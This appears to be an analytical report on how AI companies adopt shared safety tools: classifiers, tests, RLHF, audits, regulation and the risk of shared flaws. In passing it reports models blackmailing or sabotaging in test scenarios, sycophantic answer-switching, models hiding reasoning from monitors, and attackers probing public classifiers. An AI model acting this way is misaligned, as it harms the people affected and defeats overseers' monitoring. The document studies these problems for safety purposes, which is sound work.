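In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outsiders examine its in-house work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, with staff on site, to judge how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose). OpenAI keeps its own tests and has outsiders vet them, which could address doubts about the tests' quality without the work of integrating someone else's.

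### Classifiers for application developers

Companies share classifiers less openly than tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built their own, and xAI mentions an input filter for questions about dangerous chemistry and biology but doesn't say where it came from. Free classifiers are mainly aimed at application developers.

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. It classifies a conversation as "safe" or "unsafe" using a list of forbidden categories, which developers can edit, and names any category violated. Developers have to run this second model on every request, and again on every answer if they check both. Meta warns that Llama Guard may be open to manipulation and that some categories, such as defamation, require up-to-date facts it may not have. The licence is free for most companies, but Meta's largest rivals need special permission. NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit from the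 chipmaker NVIDIA, has a ready-made connection to Llama Guard, which makes adoption easier but doesn't show how many products use Llama Guard.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a classifier in two sizes that developers can download and use freely. Most classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules means training them again. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy as input with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy.

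This flexibility takes a lot of computing. The larger version needs an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. If renting one costs $3 an hour, running it continuously costs about $2,200 a month, even if few people use the product. OpenAI warns that the model can be too slow and expensive to check everything on a platform, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

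OpenAI uses a related internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and in some launches has used as much as 16% of its total computing on this kind of reasoning. To keep the work manageable, small, fast classifiers select what needs a closer look. If a product receives a million messages a day and the reasoning model takes one second on each, checking one day's messages one at a time would take more than 11 days. If a fast filter passes on only 5% of them, checking takes about 14 hours. An application developer who downloads only gpt-oss-safeguard still has to find and connect a filter.

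Developers must also write the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. The company released six ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic role-play, but says they don't include all its internal safeguards.

The nonprofit ROOST, which helped with the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, describes it in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a moderation model "currently used in some of the most consequential products". This overstates the model's connection to OpenAI's Safety Reasoner. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner and reports separate scores for the two. A developer therefore can't treat Safety Reasoner's record as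 proof that the free model works equally well.

The release also has critics. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, quotes David Krueger, an AI safety professor, who warns that attackers can study a public classifier to find ways around it. Robert Trager of Oxford thinks determined attackers would succeed anyway, so a free classifier is still useful against less determined ones. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worries that widespread adoption would make one company's view of safety the standard. Developers can write their own policies, which partly addresses his concern, but the model still interprets them.

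There is little evidence of deployment. OpenAI names Discord, SafetyKit, Tomoro and ROOST as early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard, but testing the model does not mean they deployed it. As of August 2026, OpenAI's download page showed 5,595 downloads of the larger version in a month. This figure does not show how many teams use the model, because one team can download it many times and another can use a copy hosted elsewhere without being counted. The model can also sort ordinary website posts, so some users may not be using it to guard an AI model.

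### The earlier experience with fairness toolkits

Several years earlier, around 2018, IBM, Microsoft and others began releasing a similar set of free tools for application developers. These fairness toolkits check whether a machine-learning system treats groups of people differently. If a lender's system approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a toolkit reports a gap of 15 percentage points. The lender still has to decide whether the gap is unfair and what to do about it.

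Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Researchers had concentrated on correcting algorithms, but many product teams wanted help collecting better data. Teams often didn't know users' race or gender, so even with a free tool they could not have compared approval rates between groups. They also wanted guidance for their own kind of product, because a method designed for loan decisions may be of little use for a chatbot.

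In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues watched practitioners think aloud as they used fairness toolkits. Participants had trouble adapting the toolkits to their own problems and wanted more help explaining the results to colleagues without technical training. They were willing to try the toolkits, so simple prejudice against outside tools is unlikely to explain their difficulties. But the study was small and can't show how many companies rejected the toolkits.

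gpt-oss-safeguard presents a similar difficulty. Installing it is a small part of the job for a team that doesn't know what its policy should be. OpenAI's ready-made policies are a sensible response, though it's too early to tell whether they increase adoption.

### Published principles and borrowed methods

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. Both companies have waived copyright in their current documents, so anyone can copy them.

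Each company uses its own document and has no obvious reason to adopt the other's. A behaviour specification partly describes the product a company wants to sell, so by Spolsky's rule the company should write it in-house. A competitor could also train a model on either document without telling anyone. Similar behaviour in that model would not prove that the competitor had done this, because companies can arrive at the same principles independently.

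The methods for teaching a model such principles are easier to trace. xAI describes training Grok to reason about its policy on refusals in a way "similar in spirit" to deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI published in 2024. For some subjects, xAI also uses techniques similar to another OpenAI method, which trains a model to give the most helpful safe answer instead of simply refusing. xAI borrowed these ideas from a competitor but wrote its own policy and ran its own training. This resembles the reuse that Leveson and Weiss recommended, in which engineers take an existing design and write new code from it, and it would not show up in a count of installed packages.

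Anthropic has gone further and released software that other developers can use to change how their models behave. The software sets up AI agents to research ways of correcting alignment failures through training. Anthropic hasn't tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, so a cautious developer has good reason to wait before using it.

### Training from human feedback

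The most successful shared method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, testing it on video games and simulated robots. To use it on a language model, a developer shows people two answers and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts people's choices:

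probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points higher. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed in November. By July 2023 Meta had collected over a million human comparisons to train Llama 2, and in 2026 xAI described training Grok on "human and synthetic reward signals". Within a few years, competing companies had made a research method standard practice.

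Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread quickly because it made models much more useful, so the developers who paid for the training gained from it and little of the benefit went to outsiders. The method was also published, so each developer could adapt it to its own systems and data without depending on a competitor's code. Smaller developers got more help from free software such as Hugging Face's TRL library. In 2023, Stanford researchers published a simpler method, direct preference optimization, that needs no separate reward model. It probably helped by reducing the work involved.

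This history is weaker evidence about components whose main benefit is safety. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers may protect the public without making the product more attractive, so a developer might adopt human feedback but ignore the classifier.

Developers who adopted the method also took on a risk of sycophancy, because it trains models on people's choices, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Anthropic researchers helped document this in 2023 and published tests for it. xAI now uses one of these tests, which involves suggesting a wrong answer to the model. Grok 4 switched its answer in 7% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 4%.

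### Differences between companies and gaps in disclosure

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− | Yes |
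| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | D− | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | No |

These grades don't measure the use of shared components. xAI received an F overall, and the Index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, yet it is the clearest case of a frontier developer adopting a rival's tool. A company with few safety staff may gain the most from borrowing tools, because it would often have none otherwise. One case can't establish that, but it shows that a company can use good shared tests and still have poor safety practices overall.

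The information-sharing grades help indicate how much to infer when a company doesn't mention a tool. Suppose that half of all developers use a certain tool, and that developers who don't use it never claim to. If 80% of users disclose it, a developer who doesn't mention the tool has about a 17% chance of using it. If only 20% of users disclose it, the chance is about 44%, close to the 50% estimate before reading the system card.

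Outsiders, then, can hardly tell whether DeepSeek and Mistral don't use outside tools or just don't disclose them. Even companies with better grades may have reasons not to name a tool, such as to keep models from learning about a test or to avoid advertising a competitor's work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, any of which could include an outside tool.

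System cards are also poor evidence of which tools companies have rejected. They describe the tests a company ran, and the company has little reason to mention a tool that its engineers tried for a month and abandoned. Apollo's account is valuable because it covers the doubts, the trial and the software Apollo gave up. The Institute already surveys companies about external testing, so it could also ask which shared tools they tried, which they kept and what those tools replaced.

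## What this predicts for shared alignment components

AI developers have been choosing among shared alignment components for only a few years. Encryption libraries, memory-safe languages and web security have a much longer record, which supports some predictions about what AI developers will adopt next. The reliability of these predictions depends on how closely alignment components resemble the older ones, and the resemblance is weak in several ways.

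### No agreed definition of correct

The HACL* developers could prove their encryption code correct because exact definitions of what each algorithm should compute already existed. Nobody has written such a definition of an honest or obedient model. Suppose one classifier blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 4% of harmless ones, and another blocks 90% and 1%. If a product receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, the first classifier misses 5 dangerous requests and blocks about 40,000 harmless ones, while the second misses 10 and blocks about 10,000. Two sensible developers could disagree about which is better, so one might reject a component that the other considers excellent.

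Developers have public tests for some failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that improve scores on such tests for ten kinds of failure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. With such tests, a company can compare an outside fix with its own, but it may also find it easier to have an agent invent a new fix than to adopt one. Other problems, such as getting a model to reveal everything it knows, have no such test, so a developer would largely have to trust that a component for them works.

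### From one model to another

An encryption library offers the same secrecy in a hospital and in a bank, but the effect of alignment training depends on the model.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted the temptation cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also gave good ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of the same kind. The same result was then achieved with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI advises a user who has an ethical dilemma instead of facing temptation itself.

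The two datasets gave similar scores on the test, but the small one was better. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits. A company choosing between the datasets on test scores alone would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Lindsey (2026) similarly writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

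Those results all come from Anthropic's models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can still adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different behaviour specifications. A company that adds someone else's dataset to its own earlier training may therefore get a different result.

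OpenAI reported that training on realistic scenarios meant to encourage traits such as truthfulness improved a model on several alignment tests, but outsiders didn't have the scenarios. Two outside researchers, Samyani and Jozdien (2026), wrote their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and tried to reproduce the result on other models. They reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, a free OpenAI model, but got much weaker results on two others. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those two models or that newer models had less room to improve. The second explanation would be less worrying for anyone who wants to share training data.

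Some fixes do carry over from one model to another. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. So a company shouldn't assume that an outside component will fail on its model, but it does have to check whether the component works there.

It also has to check again when the model changes. One way to catch misbehaviour is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A shared monitor that worked on last year's model may miss problems in this year's, whereas AES is just as strong after a hospital replaces its servers. Leveson's argument that safety depends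 on the whole system therefore applies more strongly to alignment components than to encryption libraries.

### Secrecy and few buyers

The maker of an alignment component often can't test it on the models that matter most, because companies keep them private, whereas anyone can test a free encryption library on a laptop. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises recent work by Goodfire, a firm that studies what happens inside models, but adds that outsiders have no idea whether the techniques apply to companies' unpublished designs.

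Popular encryption libraries have thousands of users, while the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine leading AI companies. Most of these companies can afford to build what they need or buy the supplier. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. An acquisition could leave OpenAI's rivals with one fewer neutral supplier.

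A small market can also adopt a component quickly. A few large registrars accounted for most of the extra DNSSEC signing in the Netherlands and Sweden, and a similar number of AI companies could make a component standard practice if they agreed on it. But there are only nine companies to observe, so one company's decision can make a prediction look right or wrong.

### Six predictions

The predictions in the table run to the end of 2028. Each percentage is a rough judgement of how likely the prediction is to come true if its condition holds. "Index companies" are the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index.

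| If | Then | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations keep releasing both tests and ready-made training data or software | More frontier developers will use outside tests than outside training components | 90% | As many index companies report training on outsiders' alignment data or software as report using outside tests |
| A company publishes an alignment training method that works | Rivals will use the idea but write their own code and data | 80% | Three index companies report training a released model with a rival's alignment code and data largely unchanged |
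| A rival and a neutral body offer similar tools | Frontier developers will more often choose the neutral body's | 60% | Rivals' tools gain at least as many new frontier users as similar tools from neutral bodies |
| A model supplier switches on a safeguard for its customers | Most application developers will rely on it and install no other | 85% | A representative survey finds that most have added or substituted another safeguard |
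| A component mainly protects outsiders and makes the product slower or less useful | Most frontier developers will not adopt it without a law, a contract or large losses | 70% | Five index companies adopt such a component without any of these pressures |
| A rule or pledge requires a component, but nobody measures its effect | A larger share of adopters will use it in name only | 75% | Inspectors find real use as often among companies that had to adopt it as among those that chose to |

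### Tests and training components

Programmers adopted huge numbers of tiny packages once package managers made installation easy, whereas Rust has spread slowly because teams have to learn it and connect it to old code. A test is more like a tiny package, because it sits outside the model and a developer who dislikes the results can delete it. A training component changes the model itself, and the developer may discover only after an expensive training run that it made the model worse at something else. Meta and xAI each used several outside tests on a single model, but there is hardly any public record of a frontier developer training on a competitor's alignment data.

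Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread quickly even though it changes training, but developers copied the method rather than anyone's data. AI agents are a stronger reason to doubt the prediction. Chen and colleagues' agents trained a model in runs of about half an hour on a single chip. If agents could fit an outside dataset to a frontier model with nearly as little time and compute, adoption of training components might catch up with that of tests.

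If the prediction is right, developers' ability to find problems will improve faster than their ability to fix them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute make a similar point, that "detection is not prevention", in criticizing the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning.

### Methods without the code

The developers of the nine Java systems took AES from outside and wrote thousands of lines of their own code around it. A frontier developer has even more reason to do this, because its training system is private and unlike anyone else's. Rivals already borrow ideas from each other in this way, as xAI did from OpenAI. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team drew on Anthropic's research into models that detect when they are being tested. In that research, a simple technique for changing a model's internal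 activity worked better than more complex ones.

Rebuilding a method from its description is risky, however. In one step of Kutasov and colleagues' method, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, close to the original 22%. A rival who overlooked it would conclude that the method barely works. This is a good reason to copy the original code and data, as Firefox and Python did with HACL*'s verified code.

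But the data reflects Anthropic's constitution, so a competitor with different principles would have to replace the part that matters most. Rebuilding therefore still seems more likely than reuse, and some of the copies will probably be faulty, as home-made encryption schemes built around AES often are.

### Rivals and neutral bodies

German manufacturers resisted knowledge from competitors but not from other outsiders. xAI's use of Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, is evidence against expecting the same resistance from AI companies, but xAI had few safety staff. A leading company with its own auditing tools would have less need for a rival's, and would risk more pride or reputation by using them.

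The confidence is only 60% because frontier developers have borrowed one another's tests so freely. Resistance should be stronger if a component gives its owner some power over the user. For example, if a company used a classifier hosted by a rival, the rival would see the messages of the company's customers and could change the price or the rules. A downloaded test carries neither risk, so a neutral owner might make little difference to tests but a lot to services.

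Petri's transfer to Meridian Labs can't show on its own whether neutral ownership increases adoption. If three more companies adopt Petri by 2028, they may have been waiting for it to improve. Comparing several tools of similar age and quality, some owned by a rival and some by a neutral organization, would be more informative.

### Defaults for application developers

Many Android developers used an insecure encryption mode, and many site owners used HTTPS, because someone else had set those defaults. Someone who builds a product on another company's model is in much the same position. If the supplier has already switched on a safeguard, they may never look for another.

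Developers are more likely to turn off a default that gets in their way. If a supplier's filter blocks questions about overdoses, the developers of an app for emergency doctors will turn it off if they can, just as website developers allowed unsafe scripts so that their pages would keep working. The prediction also doesn't cover developers who download a model and run it themselves, since no supplier switches anything on for them.

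A model supplier's choice of default could therefore protect more people than a free classifier that each developer has to find and install. A mistake in that default could also spread to every product built on the model.

### Components that mainly protect outsiders

In the worked comparison of adopting and building, a team that bore little of the loss from a failure sometimes went without protection altogether. Frontier developers are in this position when a safeguard protects the public but slows their product. But they cooperate when their own revenue is at stake. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information to detect competitors who copy their models by collecting the models' answers. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

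Restraint that costs a company money has been less durable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Some of the companies cited what competitors might do as a reason.

On the other hand, companies may begin to bear more of the harm themselves. The Institute notes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and one large judgment could cost more than running a slow classifier. OpenAI already spends heavily on safety reasoning in some launches. Some of that spending protects its own reputation, so it is hard to say that a safeguard benefits only outsiders. This is the main reason the confidence isn't higher than 70%.

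### Required use without measured results

Pressure to show participation led to feigned adoption at NASA, and the DNSSEC discounts increased signing more than protection. An AI company under similar pressure could run a required test, file the results and release the model unchanged.

Frontier developers might find it harder to pretend they have adopted a shared component, because there are few of them and journalists, researchers and governments watch them closely. But outsiders mostly see what a company publishes, and at NASA it took a researcher on the inside to identify who was pretending. Nominal adoption can also be a stage on the way to real use, so an inspection in the first few months could lead to too pessimistic a conclusion.

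### The White House accord and the EU code

One such requirement is about to take effect. In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

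*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies then agreed to do. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes one purpose of the controls, ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

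These dates are easy to check, but most concern whether a company has hired or announced something. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract. The DNSSEC discounts suggest that the government would do better to ask for a result, such as the share of simulated break-ins that a company's controls stopped.

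Auditors are worried about standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both articles are by people in the auditing business, who would benefit from rules that favour established firms. Their concern is still reasonable, because a thorough audit costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing, so a company has a reason to choose a superficial one if either would satisfy the accord.

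The accord could help shared components spread even though its published deadlines don't name any. An auditor with several clients would probably prefer to use the same tests for all of them, much as hosting companies set up Let's Encrypt for all their customers at once. The auditor would then have to learn the tool, but each client could get the results without doing the integration work.

The European Union's rules have more legal force. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter calls for makers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and usually to bring in independent evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act lets the European Commission fine suppliers of general-purpose models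 from August 2026.

Approaching American and European deadlines seem to have changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had issued fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. We would expect this if rules did more to get documents written than to change what engineers do, but the Institute assessed the frameworks before the Commission could fine anyone. As with the Cyber Resilience Act, companies can also comply without using any shared components.

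### Shared standards and the antitrust suit

A safety-qualified Rust compiler saved engineers some of their assurance work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a similar attempt through the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found. The foundation will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. It aims to produce evidence that others can reuse when different organisations make the model, the computing infrastructure and the application.

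How much evidence a team can reuse depends on what the evidence is about. If the hospital team added a chatbot to its patient-records system, it could reuse evidence that the model resisted a certain set of attacks, but it would still have to establish which records the chatbot can open and what happens if it is wrong. OpenAI says that evaluation reports should state which system the evaluators tested, which tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities and how they checked the results. Leveson and Weiss wanted engineers to record assumptions of this sort. Without them, the hospital couldn't tell whether the evidence applied to its chatbot.

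Companies that cooperate on safety may face legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day.

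Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs don't oppose companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani reports in a longer version of the story that they also don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

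On that reasoning, free tools should be fairly safe from this kind of suit. When Anthropic released Petri and xAI chose to use it, neither had to promise the other anything about its products. An agreement among rivals not to release a model until it passes a shared test would be much closer to what the plaintiffs describe, because it could delay products. The same test would probably carry less legal risk if a government agency required it.

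The courts haven't decided any of this, and cautious company lawyers may discourage even harmless cooperation in the meantime. The suit is therefore most likely to hold back agreements on common limits, which are the agreements that would help most when each company fears falling behind if it shows restraint.

### One shared flaw

Wide adoption of even a good component also has a drawback. If every company uses the same classifier, an attacker who finds one way around it can use it against all of them. If six companies used six different classifiers, the attacker would have to find a way around each one. The Heartbleed bug did so much damage because so many websites relied on OpenSSL.

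The illustrative failure rates from the worked comparison show what is at stake. Suppose that a home-made safeguard has an 8% chance of a serious flaw and a shared one has a 2% chance, and that six companies need one:

| | Six home-made safeguards | One shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies exposed | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Chance that at least one company is exposed | 39% | 2% |
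| Chance that all six are exposed at once | About 1 in 4 million | 2% |

If a single failure anywhere could cause a catastrophe, the companies should share a component, because sharing cuts the chance of at least one failure from 39% to 2%. If society could cope with one failure but not with six at once, using different components looks far safer. People may disagree about sharing because they disagree about which of these dangers is worse.

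The one-in-four-million figure is much too optimistic because it assumes that the six companies make mistakes independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, since people tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues note that AI models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in the same kind of fictional dilemma. In Claude's case, they think the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, such as science fiction about dangerous AI. Other companies train on much of the same text, so their models can share a flaw even if the companies share no components.

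A shared part is also easier to repair. When someone finds a flaw in it, one correction can protect everyone who updates, whereas flaws in six home-made parts have to be found separately. Obscurity also protects a home-made part less than it used to. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, in some cases for under $50 a run. At such prices, attackers can afford to examine a classifier that only one company uses. The finding also confirms that widely shared software can contain serious flaws for years.

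The case for variety is strongest for tests. If every company trains its models until they pass the same test, all the companies may miss problems that the test doesn't measure. Training Claude on scenarios like those in a test had roughly this effect. Developers would be safer with several shared tests from different makers, plus some private tests that no model has been trained on.

Companies can also combine a shared safeguard with their own. On the figures above, both would be flawed in only 0.16% of cases if their flaws were independent. The true figure would be higher because the two would share some mistakes, and running both costs more and blocks more harmless requests. Frontier developers already combine outside and in-house tests, and they could afford to do the same with classifiers. A small application developer usually has to choose one, and the shared safeguard will often be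 the better choice if people keep checking it.
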